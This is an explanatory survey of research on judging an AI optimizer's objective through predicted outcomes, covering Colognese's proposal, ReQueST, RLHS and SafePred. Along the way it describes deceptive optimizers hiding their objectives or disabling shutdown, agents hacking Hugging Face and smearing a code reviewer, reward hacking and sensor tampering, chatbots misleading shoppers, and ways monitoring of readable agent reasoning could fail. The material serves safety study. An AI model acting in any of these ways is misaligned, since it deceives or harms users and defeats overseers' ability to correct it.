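# Evaluating an Optimizer's Objective Through Learned Models of Predicted Outcomes

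## Judging an objective by the outcome it would bring about

Some AI systems, called *optimizers*, select actions because those actions lead to a particular result. The criterion an optimizer uses to select its actions is its *objective*. The people in charge of an optimizer may know its objective, because they wrote it or found it by studying the system's internal workings, but not know whether they would welcome the outcome of pursuing it. In one proposal from AI safety research, a learned model predicts that outcome, someone judges it, and the system goes ahead only if the judgment is favorable. Paul Colognese (2023) described a general version of this idea, and several reasons it might not work, in *Towards a solution to the alignment problem via objective detection and evaluation*.

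### Two small optimizers

Colognese's *Notes on internal objectives in toy models of agents* describes two systems simple enough to write down almost in full. One is a thermostat. It reads the room temperature $T$ and switches on a radiator when $T$ is at or below a target $T^*$, and an air conditioner when $T$ is above it. As a neural network it needs only two internal units,

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; T^* - T), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; T - T^*),$$

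and it takes the action that belongs to the larger one (the radiator, if they tie). With a target of 21 °C and a room at 18 °C, $h_1$ is 3 and $h_2$ is 0, so the radiator comes on. A rule like this, which maps situations to actions, is a *policy*.

The other system solves mazes. Each maze holds a mouse, a yellow star and a red gem, and the system must output a sequence of moves that brings the mouse to the star. It goes through every sequence up to a fixed length. For each one, a *world model*, meaning a predictor of how an environment changes in response to actions, simulates where the mouse would end up. A value function scores that end state, and the system carries out the sequence with the highest score. The value function is the distance from mouse to star in squares, ignoring walls, with a minus sign in front:

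$$V = -\left(|x_{\text{mouse}} - x_{\text{star}}| + |y_{\text{mouse}} - y_{\text{star}}|\right).$$

The score reaches its maximum, 0, when the mouse stands on the star. The gem's coordinates are also inputs, but they don't affect the score.

Unlike the thermostat, the maze solver predicts the effects of its actions. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, illustrates this difference with a thermostat rewired to drive an air conditioner instead of a heater. The thermostat cools the room it should warm, and calls for more cooling as the temperature falls, because it has no representation of what its switch does.

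An *overseer* is any person, team or other AI system that can inspect, correct or stop the optimizer. A *predictor* is a learned model that predicts what will happen, or what sensors will show, if the optimizer takes given actions. The *judge* is the person or model that rates a predicted outcome as good or bad. The overseer may do this itself or delegate it.

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) uses "optimizing system" more broadly, for any physical process that moves predictably toward a small set of target configurations from a wide range of starting points, despite disturbances on the way. Such a process doesn't have to compare actions, so it may have no internal criterion for an overseer to find. Colognese's proposal requires a system that does compare actions by such a criterion.

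### The proposal in four steps

Colognese wrote the post during SERI MATS, a training program for alignment researchers, and asked which abilities would be enough for an overseer in an idealized setting, leaving practical obstacles for later. The procedure they support runs as follows:

1. Detect every objective of the optimizer, during training and again in deployment, since objectives may change while the system runs.
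2. Predict the outcome that pursuing those objectives would lead to.
3. Judge that outcome as good, bad or irreversibly bad.
4. Intervene before the outcome is realized, by shutting the system down if the outcome is irreversibly bad.

Colognese uses "evaluation" for both prediction and judgment. His "irreversibly bad" category covers existential catastrophe, deceiving the overseer, and removing the overseer's power to shut the system down. He claims that an overseer with all these abilities can keep an optimizer from ever achieving an irreversibly bad objective.

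The argument for this claim is that disabling the off switch is itself an irreversibly bad outcome, so the overseer catches that objective like any other and keeps the off switch unless it loses it for some unrelated reason. This is nearly true by definition, and the only difficulty is whether anyone could have the abilities it assumes. Colognese also wants optimizers that mostly pursue good objectives, which would require either a way to write objectives into a system directly or training that selects for good ones. Even then, the overseer would have to keep monitoring the system unless it could verify that the system's future objectives will stay good.

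### Why the target should exist before the outcome

The procedure works only if the overseer can find the objective in time to act. Colognese expects this to be possible because the outcomes that matter, such as a working factory, a profitable business or a new scientific discovery, are very unlikely to come about by accident. A system that reliably produces one has to pick out the few action sequences that lead to it from an enormous number of possible ones, probably by some form of planning. To do so, it must already use information that distinguishes those sequences from the rest.

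Colognese calls this *internal target information*. He describes it as a cause of the outcome, meaning that the outcome would not occur without it, and says it exists inside the system for some time before the outcome occurs. He offers this as an intuition, does not define "objective" in the 2023 post, and doubts that his assumptions hold exactly as stated.

In the thermostat, the information is the constant $T^*$, but even there it can be hard to recognize. If we double the weights and constants that feed the two internal units and halve the weights that lead out of them, the thermostat behaves exactly as before, but the stored number becomes 42. Any positive scaling factor would also leave the behavior unchanged. In the maze solver, no single weight stands for "reach the star". An overseer would have to locate the value function inside the network, recognize that its output is a score for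 states of the world, and then search for the state that scores highest. Colognese thinks locating and recognizing the value function would be the hardest part.

There is some evidence from real systems that a model's internal states can predict its behavior. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) cites experiments in which a language model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) predicted what it would do, and applies the idea to AI agents by reading their internal state just before each action. An overseer can then learn of the next step in advance, such as a call to a software tool. The proposal requires much more, because the overseer would have to learn in advance where a long series of steps is heading.

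Colognese saw an easier way to monitor objectives in agents built from language models. His post *Aligned AI via monitoring objectives in AutoGPT-like systems* concerns programs that call a language model repeatedly, feeding the text from one call into later ones. If no single call can pursue an objective alone, the objective has to pass between calls as text, where the overseer can read it. He warned that this could fail if optimizing the whole agent for performance favored compressed messages that people cannot read, or if a deceptive call wrote text that concealed its aim.

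The hope has partly held up. According to Levine, when AI agents hacked the model-hosting site Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators relied on readable transcripts in which the agents reasoned about how to carry out the hack, but they read them after it had happened. Levine also notes that newer models can increasingly reason without writing it down, which weakens the assumption that a single call does little by itself.

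### Why behavior alone is not enough

An overseer could instead infer the optimizer's objective from its behavior. Colognese argues against relying on this, because training selects systems that look good to the overseer, and two systems with different objectives may act identically on every input the overseer tries. Choosing inputs on which they would act differently helps, and he recommends it. But a deceptive system that is capable enough and aware of its situation can produce whatever behavior looks good during training, so in the worst case the overseer should treat external behavior as corrupted evidence.

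The problem arises even without deception. A system's actions depend on both its goal and its beliefs about the world, and Levine points out that the same behavior is consistent with many pairings of a goal with a world model. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that researchers are often unsure of both the goals and the beliefs of the system they are studying. Arghal, Chen and colleagues add in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) that an agent may fail at a task because it lacks the ability, whatever its goal.

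Arghal and colleagues' own tests show how ambiguous behavior can be. They had a language model navigate a grid toward a goal square, and in some grids they placed a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward it. They conjecture that the model had absorbed an association between keys and progress in games, but its moves alone don't show whether the key was a second objective. This is partly why they also examined the model's activations, from which they could recover the goal's approximate location.

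Inspecting a system's internals has its own problems. Colognese grants that a capable deceptive system might make its objective unreadable, and answers that the overseer must detect the objective to deceive before the system has fully hidden it. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, make a deeper objection that applies to both behavioral and internal methods. For example, the goal of a mouse that runs toward cheese could be that piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger, and the mouse might or might not still run if it could only eat the cheese tomorrow. They conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits the system.

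If they are right, the detection step may have no unique correct answer. That is not always a problem, because the overseer needs to distinguish two descriptions of an objective only when they lead to outcomes that the judge would rate differently. "This cheese" and "any cheese" lead to the same outcome in a maze with one piece of cheese, but to different outcomes in a grocery store. An overseer who has seen only the maze has no way to know which description to give the predictor.

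### Two sources for the prediction

If detection succeeds, the overseer has a representation of the objective but still has to work out what outcome it would bring about. Colognese gives two reasons why the representation may not reveal this. It may be in a form too alien for anyone to interpret, or it may contain too little information. The maze solver's objective, for example, covers only the mouse and the star, and leaves out everything else a judge might care about. With enough understanding of the system's internals, the overseer might be able to translate the representation directly into a description of the outcome. Otherwise the overseer needs a predictor, and Colognese suggests two sources for one.

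The overseer can train its own predictive model on examples that pair an objective, or the optimizer's internal state, with the outcome that followed. Colognese's notes sketch this for the maze solver. A probe, a small model that takes another network's internal activity as input, learns to predict the end state the solver brings about. The probe would probably learn a compact rule, such as "the mouse's position equals the star's position", and the overseer could then study which internal quantities the probe uses.

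The method's weak point is that its examples come from outcomes that have already happened. It therefore assumes that the optimizer was pursuing its real objective, and that this objective was acceptable, while the overseer collected the examples. If the optimizer was already deceptive, the probe picks up the aim it was temporarily pursuing instead of its final one.

The other source is the predictor that the optimizer already uses, if it has one. The thermostat has none, but the maze solver simulates the end of every plan it considers, so an overseer could read the simulated end state of the winning plan before the mouse moves. The overseer would then benefit from whatever information the optimizer has about its surroundings, which for a very capable system may be more than any separately trained predictor can match.

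Borrowing the optimizer's predictions also means taking on its mistakes. Levine describes a delivery drone with a friendly goal but a faulty map. The map labels a highway as the delivery address, so the drone sets a pizza down in traffic. The drone's own prediction would have shown a successful delivery.

How easily an overseer could access such a predictor depends on how the system is built. A commenter on Colognese's 2023 post thought the objective would hardly be tractable in a large language model running as an agent, where world model, scoring and planning are not separate. The commenter recommended using a design that separates them, such as an architecture from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, and adding a model to turn predicted states into text.

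### The evaluation as an average over outcomes

Neither source yields a single certain future, so the judge has to rate a spread of possible ones. Write $g$ for the objective, $s$ for the situation in which the optimizer acts, and $c$ for its abilities, meaning the actions open to it and how well it can plan with them. Let $o$ be an outcome and $J(o)$ the score that the judge gives it. The evaluation is then

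$$\mathbb{E}\left[J(o) \mid g, s, c\right] = \sum_{o} P(o \mid g, s, c)\, J(o),$$

where $P(o \mid g, s, c)$ is the probability that the predictor assigns to the outcome.

An optimizer that maximizes expected utility uses a sum of the same form. In Levine's notation, it chooses the policy $\pi$ with the highest $\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim Q_\pi}[u(\tau)]$, where $\tau$ is a complete possible future, $Q_\pi$ is the distribution over futures that the optimizer expects $\pi$ to bring about, and $u$ is its utility function. The overseer replaces $u$ with the judge's score, and it also replaces $Q_\pi$ if it trains its own predictor instead of using the optimizer's.

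The formula includes $s$ and $c$ because the objective alone does not determine the outcome. Let $g$ be "keep the room at 21 °C". For a system that controls a heater, nearly all the probability falls on a comfortable room with people coming and going. Suppose the system also controls the door locks and can plan well enough to use them. Opening a door lets in cold air and changes the temperature, so a planner that scores plans only by their distance from 21 °C will prefer plans that keep the doors locked. The objective and the room are the same, but people are now shut inside. A weaker planner with the same locks might never find such a plan.

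Software agents have already done things of this kind. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems escaping human control, reports a case mentioned in several of its interviews, in which an agent instructed to get its code accepted tried to damage the reputation of the reviewer who had rejected the code. The same instruction is harmless when given to a program that can only edit code.

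These cases also show that Colognese's wording is imprecise. He calls an objective good or bad according to the outcome that "corresponds" to it. The outcome that corresponds to the thermostat's objective is a room at 21 °C, which is fine with or without the locks. His description of the evaluation ability is better because it concerns what *pursuing* the objectives will lead to, which is the quantity in the formula.

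An objective's average score can be high even if it risks a rare disaster. Suppose 99 outcomes in 100 score 1 and the remaining one is irreversibly bad. If the judge scores the disaster at −10, the average is 0.89 and the objective looks good. The average is negative only if the disaster scores below −99. Colognese requires that irreversibly bad objectives *never* succeed, so a separate limit on the total probability of such outcomes would fit his aim better than the average alone.

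The procedure can go wrong in three places. The prediction can be wrong, so that the judge rates a future that will not happen. The prediction can omit something, as in Colognese's example of a predicted video feed of people who look happy only because someone has forced them to. Or the judge can give a high score to an outcome that is visibly bad. For the forced smiles, Colognese looks to research on eliciting latent knowledge. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) poses the problem of getting a predictor to report facts that it uses but does not show.

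### The assumed abilities

One reader objected in a comment that the post was "building a castle in the air" because it spent much of its length assuming useful abilities. The reader would have preferred to see those abilities broken into smaller, better understood pieces, which might reveal that some assumption was too hard to satisfy or made no sense. Colognese replied that he had intended the post as framing and motivation for more concrete work, and agreed that it felt "a bit empty" as it stood.

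The objection is fair, but the post does propose an auditing game to test the missing abilities. One team claims to have tools that detect or evaluate objectives, and another team designs experiments to break those tools. Such games have since become common. In the usual variant, according to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers fine-tune a model to carry a hidden objective or some other secret, then measure how much a tool helps an auditor uncover it. It is still unclear whether success on implanted objectives carries over to ones that arise naturally.

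*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) tested two language models fitted with small add-ons, each carrying a hidden objective such as promoting a fictional dessert brand. Suppressing the internal features linked to an objective reduced its expression in the audited answers from 100% to zero, which supports the claim that internal target information causes the behavior. However, the features were found in transcripts where the behavior had already appeared, and suppressing them only while the model read the prompt had no effect, even at four times the strength. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think an overseer would have had advance notice.

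Colognese also offers a fallback for an overseer that can detect every objective but evaluate only some. The overseer permits the objectives that it can evaluate and finds good, and shuts the optimizer down whenever the optimizer begins to pursue any other. This could still be useful if simple objectives are enough for productive work. However, the overseer must still detect every objective, and even a simple one may be hard to evaluate. "Keep the room at 21 °C" is a simple objective, but its safety depends on who controls the locks. A list of permitted objectives would have to record the situations and abilities for which the overseer had checked each one, and the overseer would have to make a new prediction whenever the optimizer was given a new tool.

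## People rating imagined outcomes before an agent acts

Four years before Colognese described his procedure, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley and DeepMind built a working prototype of two of its steps, predicting an outcome and judging it. In their system, a person rates behavior that has happened only in a learned simulator, and the agent enters the real environment afterwards. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) calls the method ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization".

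In ReQueST, the overseer builds the agent's objective, so there is no hidden objective to detect. The objective is a *reward model*, a model trained on human ratings to score outcomes or behavior, and the agent acts to get high scores from it. A reward model can still favor things that nobody intended, and these are hard to see in its weights. ReQueST exposes them by generating behavior that the reward model scores highly and showing it to a person.

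### How ReQueST works

The method is meant for tasks in which a person can recognize good and dangerous behavior but can't write down a rule for either, and in which every question to the person is expensive. It has five steps:

1. Collect data from the environment without involving the person, and train a world model on them. Reddy and colleagues did this by having an agent move at random.
2. Use the world model to synthesize hypothetical trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions.
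3. Ask the person to label each step of these trajectories as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. Train the reward model on all the labels so far, then go back to step 2. Stop when the person is satisfied with what the reward model has learned.
5. Deploy an agent that plans. It simulates possible action sequences in the world model, picks the one with the highest predicted reward, carries out the first action, and plans again.

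The reward model consists of several classifiers that differ only in their random starting weights. For a step from state $s$ to state $s'$ through action $a$, it averages their probabilities for each label $c$ and computes

$$\hat{R}(s, a, s') = \sum_{c} p(c \mid s, a, s')\, R_c,$$

where $R_c$ is a fixed reward for that label. In one of the test tasks, a good step is worth 1, a neutral one 0 and an unsafe one −10. If the classifiers give a step a 60% probability of being good and a 10% probability of being unsafe, it scores 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4, and the agent will prefer to stand still.

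### Choosing what to show

Ideally, the person would label whichever trajectory most improves the deployed agent. Finding that trajectory would require averaging over all possible trajectories, so Reddy and colleagues use four simpler criteria and synthesize a separate trajectory for each.

The important criterion for judging an objective is *highest predicted reward*, which selects the behavior that the current reward model rates best. If a person finds that behavior bad or pointless, they have caught a mistake that the deployed agent would have acted on. This happened in a navigation task on a square map, with a goal region toward the lower left and a trap toward the upper right. The first labels came from demonstrations that started in the lower left corner and moved up and right into the goal. The reward model extrapolated high reward to continuing up and right past the goal, so the first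 reward-maximizing queries were in the far upper right corner. After those were labeled "neutral", later queries gathered inside the goal.

Queries with the *lowest predicted reward* show the outcomes that the reward model rates as most dangerous. They let the person confirm that these outcomes are in fact dangerous, and they add unsafe examples that a competent agent would rarely run into. In a car racing game, these clips showed the car leaving the road as fast as it could.

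Queries with the *highest uncertainty* are those on which the classifiers disagree most. On the map they clustered around the edges of the goal and the trap, and in the racing game they showed the car slowing down at the edge of the road. They also help the person decide when to stop rating. If the person also finds these cases hard to judge, the remaining uncertainty is about real ambiguities, but if they look easy, the reward model still has something to learn.

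The *novelty* criterion favors trajectories far from any already labeled, regardless of predicted reward. It is most useful early on, when the classifiers have had too little training for the other criteria to be reliable. In the racing game, it produced a stationary car because nearly all the earlier data showed the car moving.

A search that cares only about its criterion can produce images that mean nothing to a person. ReQueST therefore adds a term for realism:

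$$\tau_{\text{query}} = \arg\max_{\tau}\; \left[ J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau) \right].$$

Here $J$ is one of the four criteria, $p(\tau)$ is the probability of trajectory $\tau$ under the world model, and $\lambda$ sets how much realism counts. The best setting depended on the task. In the racing game, making every step follow the world model's prediction worked best. On the map, the agent learned the task only when $\lambda$ was zero and queries could jump anywhere.

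### Results with simulated raters

Reddy and colleagues used programs instead of people as raters, and these programs labeled steps according to a known true reward. Besides the map and the racing game, they included a task of classifying handwritten digits. Two tasks changed between training and testing. The digits were 5 to 9 in training and 0 to 4 in testing, and the agent on the map started its test in the upper right corner, next to the trap. For the baselines, the raters labeled real behavior in the training environment from an agent that either followed the current reward model or acted at random.

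ReQueST did better than both baselines on all three tasks. On the map, its reward model recognized every unsafe state, and the deployed agent never entered the trap. The baselines recognized none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model also mistook a smaller share of neutral or unsafe states for good ones, which is the kind of error an agent would exploit.

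The map experiment is weak evidence for learned prediction because Reddy and colleagues wrote its world model by hand, and each query was a single jump from the starting point to another position. The experiment shows that it helps to ask about places the agent has never been, but it didn't test whether a learned model could predict them correctly. In the digit experiment, the image generator had trained on all ten digits, including those reserved for the test. Only the racing game required a learned model of how actions change the world.

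ReQueST's advantage also depended on a change in conditions between training and testing. When Reddy and colleagues tested the digit and map agents under their training conditions, ReQueST did no better than the baselines and sometimes did worse. When they removed the criteria one at a time, performance on the map fell only without the uncertainty criterion, and performance in the racing game fell most without the lowest-reward criterion. The case for showing people outcomes with high predicted reward therefore rests more on examples like the upper right corner than on these comparisons.

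### Three-dimensional environments and human raters

These tests left open whether a learned simulator could produce images good enough for real people to rate. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried ReQueST in a first-person game with data from human contractors. The agent has to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate that the agent opens by stepping on a button. In one version the arena has no walls, and the agent can fall off the edge.

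The other version involves *sensor tampering*, which means changing what sensors show without changing what they are meant to measure. The arena contains two red blocks, and the distance between them encodes the reward an ordinary learning agent receives. An agent that pushes them apart gets a high reward without eating anything. Touching a block counts as unsafe.

To collect training data for the world model, 20 contractors spent eight hours each exploring the arena. Their instructions were to go everywhere and view everything from many angles, without falling off or touching the blocks. They produced about 15,000 trajectories and 10 million frames. The world model predicts future images from past images and a sequence of actions. Rahtz and colleagues trained it on predictions up to 150 steps ahead so that long simulations would stay coherent.

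The researchers checked the world model by comparing its predictions with real recordings held out of training. They also used a keyboard to move around inside the simulation and try things the recordings might not include, such as backing off the cliff. They tested the reward model by watching a graph of its predicted reward as they moved through the simulation.

Rating took about ten hours, far less time than exploration. A contractor watched short simulated clips and drew a curve to rate each one, high when the agent was close to an apple and at the bottom of the scale when it was near an edge or a block. The first 500 clips came from random actions, and the next 200 came from a search for behavior with the highest or lowest predicted reward.

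Rahtz and colleagues counted 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events at the cliff with ReQueST than with a standard reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error in the real environment. Even in the best case, the standard agent fell off more than 900 times before it learned not to. It eventually ate all three apples, while the ReQueST agent averaged two. In the version with blocks, the standard agent mostly tampered with them, and ReQueST was the only method that could do the task. The ReQueST agent still touched blocks fairly often in the smaller arenas, where they are hard to avoid.

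Image quality was the main limitation. Apples appeared and disappeared, and long simulations sometimes degraded into a jumble of colors. When the blocks were out of view at the start, the world model generated them in arbitrary places, so Rahtz and colleagues restricted where the agent could start. More data helped, but even a model trained on 100,000 trajectories had these faults to some extent, which suggested that the model's design was the bottleneck.

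The clips that people rated also did not always represent the states the agent reached once deployed, and the reward model's error on held-out ratings did not reliably predict how well the agent would do. Rahtz and colleagues instead chose the reward model's settings by running agents in the "real" environment, and acknowledged that nobody could do this in an actual application. They note that an overseer could in principle run the finished agent in the simulator to see whether it is safe, but their world models were neither coherent enough over a whole episode nor close enough to the real game for that.

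A check can easily miss part of the objective. The contractors' curves rewarded being near an apple, so an agent following them would stop next to the apple and stay there. Rahtz and colleagues added a handwritten bonus for when the predicted reward rose and then suddenly fell, as it does when an apple disappears. The agent found that it could collect the bonus repeatedly by walking up to an apple, turning sharply away and looking back. The search for high-reward clips had used the reward model without the bonus, so the raters had judged a different objective from the agent's.

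### Later versions of the method

Synthesizing queries by optimization is slow. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) found that ReQueST took over three minutes to generate one 50-step clip of the racing game, so a rater would have waited about four hours for the 75 clips used to train its best reward model. In their own method, DROPJ, a person drives the simulated car with the arrow keys for five minutes in total, sometimes leaving the road on purpose, and then compares pairs of clips from those drives. These clips were more varied than ReQueST's and led to better driving, although the difference in driving was only weakly significant (p = 0.06).

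In DROPJ, people also judge whether each clip is safe. If only one is, the training label puts full weight on the safe clip. If both are safe, the preferred clip gets a weight of 0.75. With these labels, the agent left the road less often than with plain preferences, but drove more cautiously and scored lower. The method tolerated many wrong answers about pairs of safe clips, but broke down once more than 15% of answers about pairs with an unsafe clip were wrong.

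Having a person drive the car saves time, but the driver then chooses what the raters see and no longer learns which behaviors the reward model scores highest. If the model gives a high score to a strange behavior that the driver never thinks to try, this could go unnoticed. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest adding a few rounds of ReQueST's optimized queries at the end to cover regions the driver missed. Those queries would also help reveal strange behaviors that the model scores highly.

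In *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024) studied what such ratings can achieve when the only data are existing records, such as a hospital's. Their method, Sim-OPRL, learns a world model from the records and simulates pairs of trajectories for an expert to compare. It picks pairs from policies that could still be the best, given the expert's answers so far. In a simulation of patients with sepsis, it reached the target performance after 225 comparisons, while the best method that drew its pairs from the recorded trajectories needed 642.

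Pace and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the resulting policy falls short of the best one. Without its logarithmic factors, the bound has the form

$$\text{shortfall} \;\leq\; \frac{A\,C}{\sqrt{N_{\text{records}}}} + \frac{B}{\sqrt{N_{\text{ratings}}}},$$

where $A$ and $B$ are constants, the two $N$s count recorded steps and expert comparisons, and $C$ is larger the less the records cover what the best policy would do. More ratings shrink only the second term. If the records barely cover the best policy, the guarantee stays weak however many comparisons the expert makes.

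### Simulated consequences for language models

Chatbots trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) raise a related problem. In RLHF, people rate a language model's answers, a reward model learns from the ratings, and further training pushes the language model toward answers that the reward model scores highly. Raters usually judge an answer right after reading it, but the quality of advice depends on what happens when someone follows it, so raters have to guess the outcome. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this rewards a chatbot for making the guess more optimistic.

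Their argument compares two ways of valuing a conversation. Let $z$ be the user's state of mind after it, $w$ the state of the world, and $U(w, z)$ the benefit the user can expect from acting in that world with that state of mind. The *foresight* value averages over the user's beliefs, and the *hindsight* value averages over a world model's:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\left[U(w, z)\right], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim P}\left[U(w, z)\right].$$

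In both values, the conversation affects what the user does next, as advice should. In the foresight value, it also shapes the beliefs $b$ that the user relies on to judge the result, so a chatbot can raise that value by falsely claiming that a television has 8K resolution. If the world model is not given the conversation, its distribution $P$ does not depend on what the chatbot said, and the false claim no longer improves the predicted outcome.

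Liang and colleagues turn this into a training method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). A simulated customer talks to the chatbot and makes a choice, and a world model simulates the result. The rater compares the service with that of another chatbot only after this simulation. The main experiment is an online store with three versions of a product. The chatbot can see every feature, but the customer has to ask about them. Buying a product without the required feature scores −1, and buying nothing scores 0. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score is 1. The chatbots were small language models from Meta's Llama family, and a larger Llama model served as the customer, world model and rater.

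In one condition, the chatbot's own underlying model simulated the consequences instead. For the smallest chatbot, trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the results were:

| When the rater judged the service | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Right after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After a larger model simulated the result | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After the chatbot's own model simulated the result | 0.49 | 0.12 |

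With immediate ratings, the chatbot learned to leave customers delighted with purchases, most of which did not meet their needs. The small model simulated results less accurately than the large one, but most of the improvement remained. This is encouraging for an overseer who wants to use an optimizer's own predictions, but the test was easy because the model had to predict only whether a product had a certain feature. Liang and colleagues had also collected the ratings before the fine-tuning began, so the fine-tuning could not change the simulator. A system that kept simulating consequences while learning from the resulting ratings might learn to simulate consequences that make its actions look good.

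The world model can still be wrong even if it does not receive the conversation as input. If it wrongly predicts that one brand always satisfies customers, the chatbot will get good ratings for recommending that brand. This would be *model exploitation*, in which a policy scores well because the predictor is wrong about that policy.

Liang and colleagues then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people, who each shopped with one chatbot and learned afterwards whether their purchase met the requirement. Right after the conversation, people rated the two kinds of chatbot about equally, at 3.74 out of 5 for RLHF and 3.69 for RLHS. Once they knew the result, the RLHF rating fell to 2.65, while the RLHS rating stayed at 3.71. Average utility was −0.16 with RLHF and 0.43 with RLHS. The regret rate, based on whether buyers returned the item, was 0.64 with RLHF and 0.23 with RLHS. The training used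 no human ratings, but in a separate check on ten scenarios, the large model's preference matched that of the majority of human participants every time.

The length of the simulation also matters. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step, stopping after $N$ steps changes the difference between two outcomes' total rewards by at most $\gamma^{N+1}/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, that is 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50, out of a maximum total of 10. The bound assumes that the simulation is accurate for those steps.

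Hindsight can be incomplete in another way. In most of the experiments, the rater learned only about the product the customer bought. One customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, at $770 and $950. The chatbot trained on this partial hindsight described the $950 model as the only suitable one, and the customer bought it. The scoring rule gives this purchase 0.81, and a rater who never learns about the cheaper model has no reason to object.

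### Where the examples of danger come from

All these methods ask people to judge danger in a simulation so that nobody has to encounter it in reality. But the simulator's training data has to include examples of danger. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that their random exploration may visit unsafe states. They respond that the world model can be reused for any number of later tasks, so the exploration need not be repeated for each one, and that the model could instead be trained on safe expert demonstrations or records of past failures.

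The 2022 study is the best test of the safe option. Every unsafe event during ReQueST's training was a mistake by a contractor exploring the environment, and Rahtz and colleagues think more careful contractors could have brought the number close to zero. They also removed every trajectory with an unsafe event, retrained the world model and collected new ratings. The resulting agent was about as safe as before, which suggests that in this game the world model did not need examples of falls in its training data.

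This is probably because the danger was visible in advance. Raters could see an edge from a step away, and their instructions were to give the lowest score for getting close to it. Rahtz and colleagues point out that some tasks give no such warning. If a robot holds a porcelain cup over a stone floor, the cup is safe until the robot opens its grip. They suggest training on plastic cups and hoping that the world model generalizes. It might not, in which case the simulation would show the porcelain cup landing intact.

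Kazantzidis and colleagues go further and say that the data *should* include past failures or controlled unsafe examples, such as a vehicle rolling gently into a foam barrier. While collecting their own data, they drove off the road on purpose, which does no harm in a video game. They are concerned that their method relies on past real-world examples, which may be hard to obtain outside large industrial laboratories.

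Sim-OPRL needs fewer examples of danger because it trains several world models and penalizes any action for which they predict different results. When Pace and colleagues removed this penalty, performance dropped in a small test environment. The penalty can keep an agent away from a cliff that no one has recorded, as long as the models make different predictions about what lies beyond the edge. But it also keeps the agent away from unfamiliar things that would have been fine, and it gives no protection where all the models make the same wrong prediction.

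Past failures and useful staged examples are both hard to get for the outcomes that worry Colognese most. If no optimizer has yet permanently disabled its off switch, there may be no past failures to learn from. A staged version, like the foam barrier, has to be harmless, but making it more harmless may make it less like the event the predictor has to recognize.

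## Automatic checks on predicted consequences

A large language model's training text includes many accounts of broken servers, deleted files and leaked passwords. Developers can therefore use the model to predict the consequences of a software agent's actions without first collecting their own examples of accidents. They can also have the model judge its predictions against written rules, without human ratings. This kind of check, called a *guardrail*, examines each action before the agent carries it out.

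Many guardrails are reactive, meaning they check only the current situation and the proposed action. *SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where this is not enough. To get a project's code running, an agent changed the version of Python in the computer's base environment. A reactive guardrail would probably have allowed the change because it solved the immediate problem. But the package managers and other important services depended on the old version, and repairing them could mean reinstalling the system.

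### How SafePred works

SafePred first turns safety documents into a list of rules. It merges duplicates and adds a general rule that every action must serve the user's task. It then checks each action that the agent proposes:

1. A language model acting as the world model receives a description of the current screen, the proposed action, the user's task, the rules, the agent's last few steps and its current plan.
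2. The model predicts the short-term consequences, which are the visible changes on the screen.
3. It also predicts the long-term consequences: whether the action moves the task forward, creates an obstacle that nobody can undo, or leads away from the goal.
4. It lists the rules that these consequences would break, and a fixed function converts the list into a risk score.
5. If the score is no higher than a set threshold, the agent acts. Otherwise the model explains the problem, and the agent revises its plan and proposes another action, up to a maximum number of attempts.

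The long-term forecast is a short text description that doesn't simulate the steps in between. Chen and colleagues consider step-by-step simulation too unreliable, partly because an attacker can insert new instructions at any stage. In one example, an agent was about to run a script with administrator rights. The world model predicted that the agent would write a placeholder password into the command, where logs or shared code could later expose it. After the warning, the agent stopped at the password prompt and waited for the user.

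Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on two benchmarks, OS-Harm and WASP, with GPT-4o as the agent and Qwen3-Max as the predictor and judge. OS-Harm has tasks in office programs, email and a code editor. WASP has websites with planted instructions meant to hijack the agent. HarmonyGuard, the strongest reactive guardrail in the comparison, also used Qwen3-Max.

| Guardrail | OS-Harm: obeyed the rules | OS-Harm: completed the task | WASP: obeyed the rules | WASP: completed the task |
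|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

These gains are large, but they provide little evidence about long-term prediction. All the WASP attacks count as short-term risks. In OS-Harm, Chen and colleagues selected 44 tasks with long-term risks, and the agent without a guardrail already obeyed the rules in all but three of them (93.2%). SafePred raised compliance to 100%, but it was only 93.1% when the long-term forecast was removed. The evidence that looking further ahead makes the agent safer therefore comes from about three tasks. A general safety prompt also raised compliance to 100%, but the agent then completed only one task.

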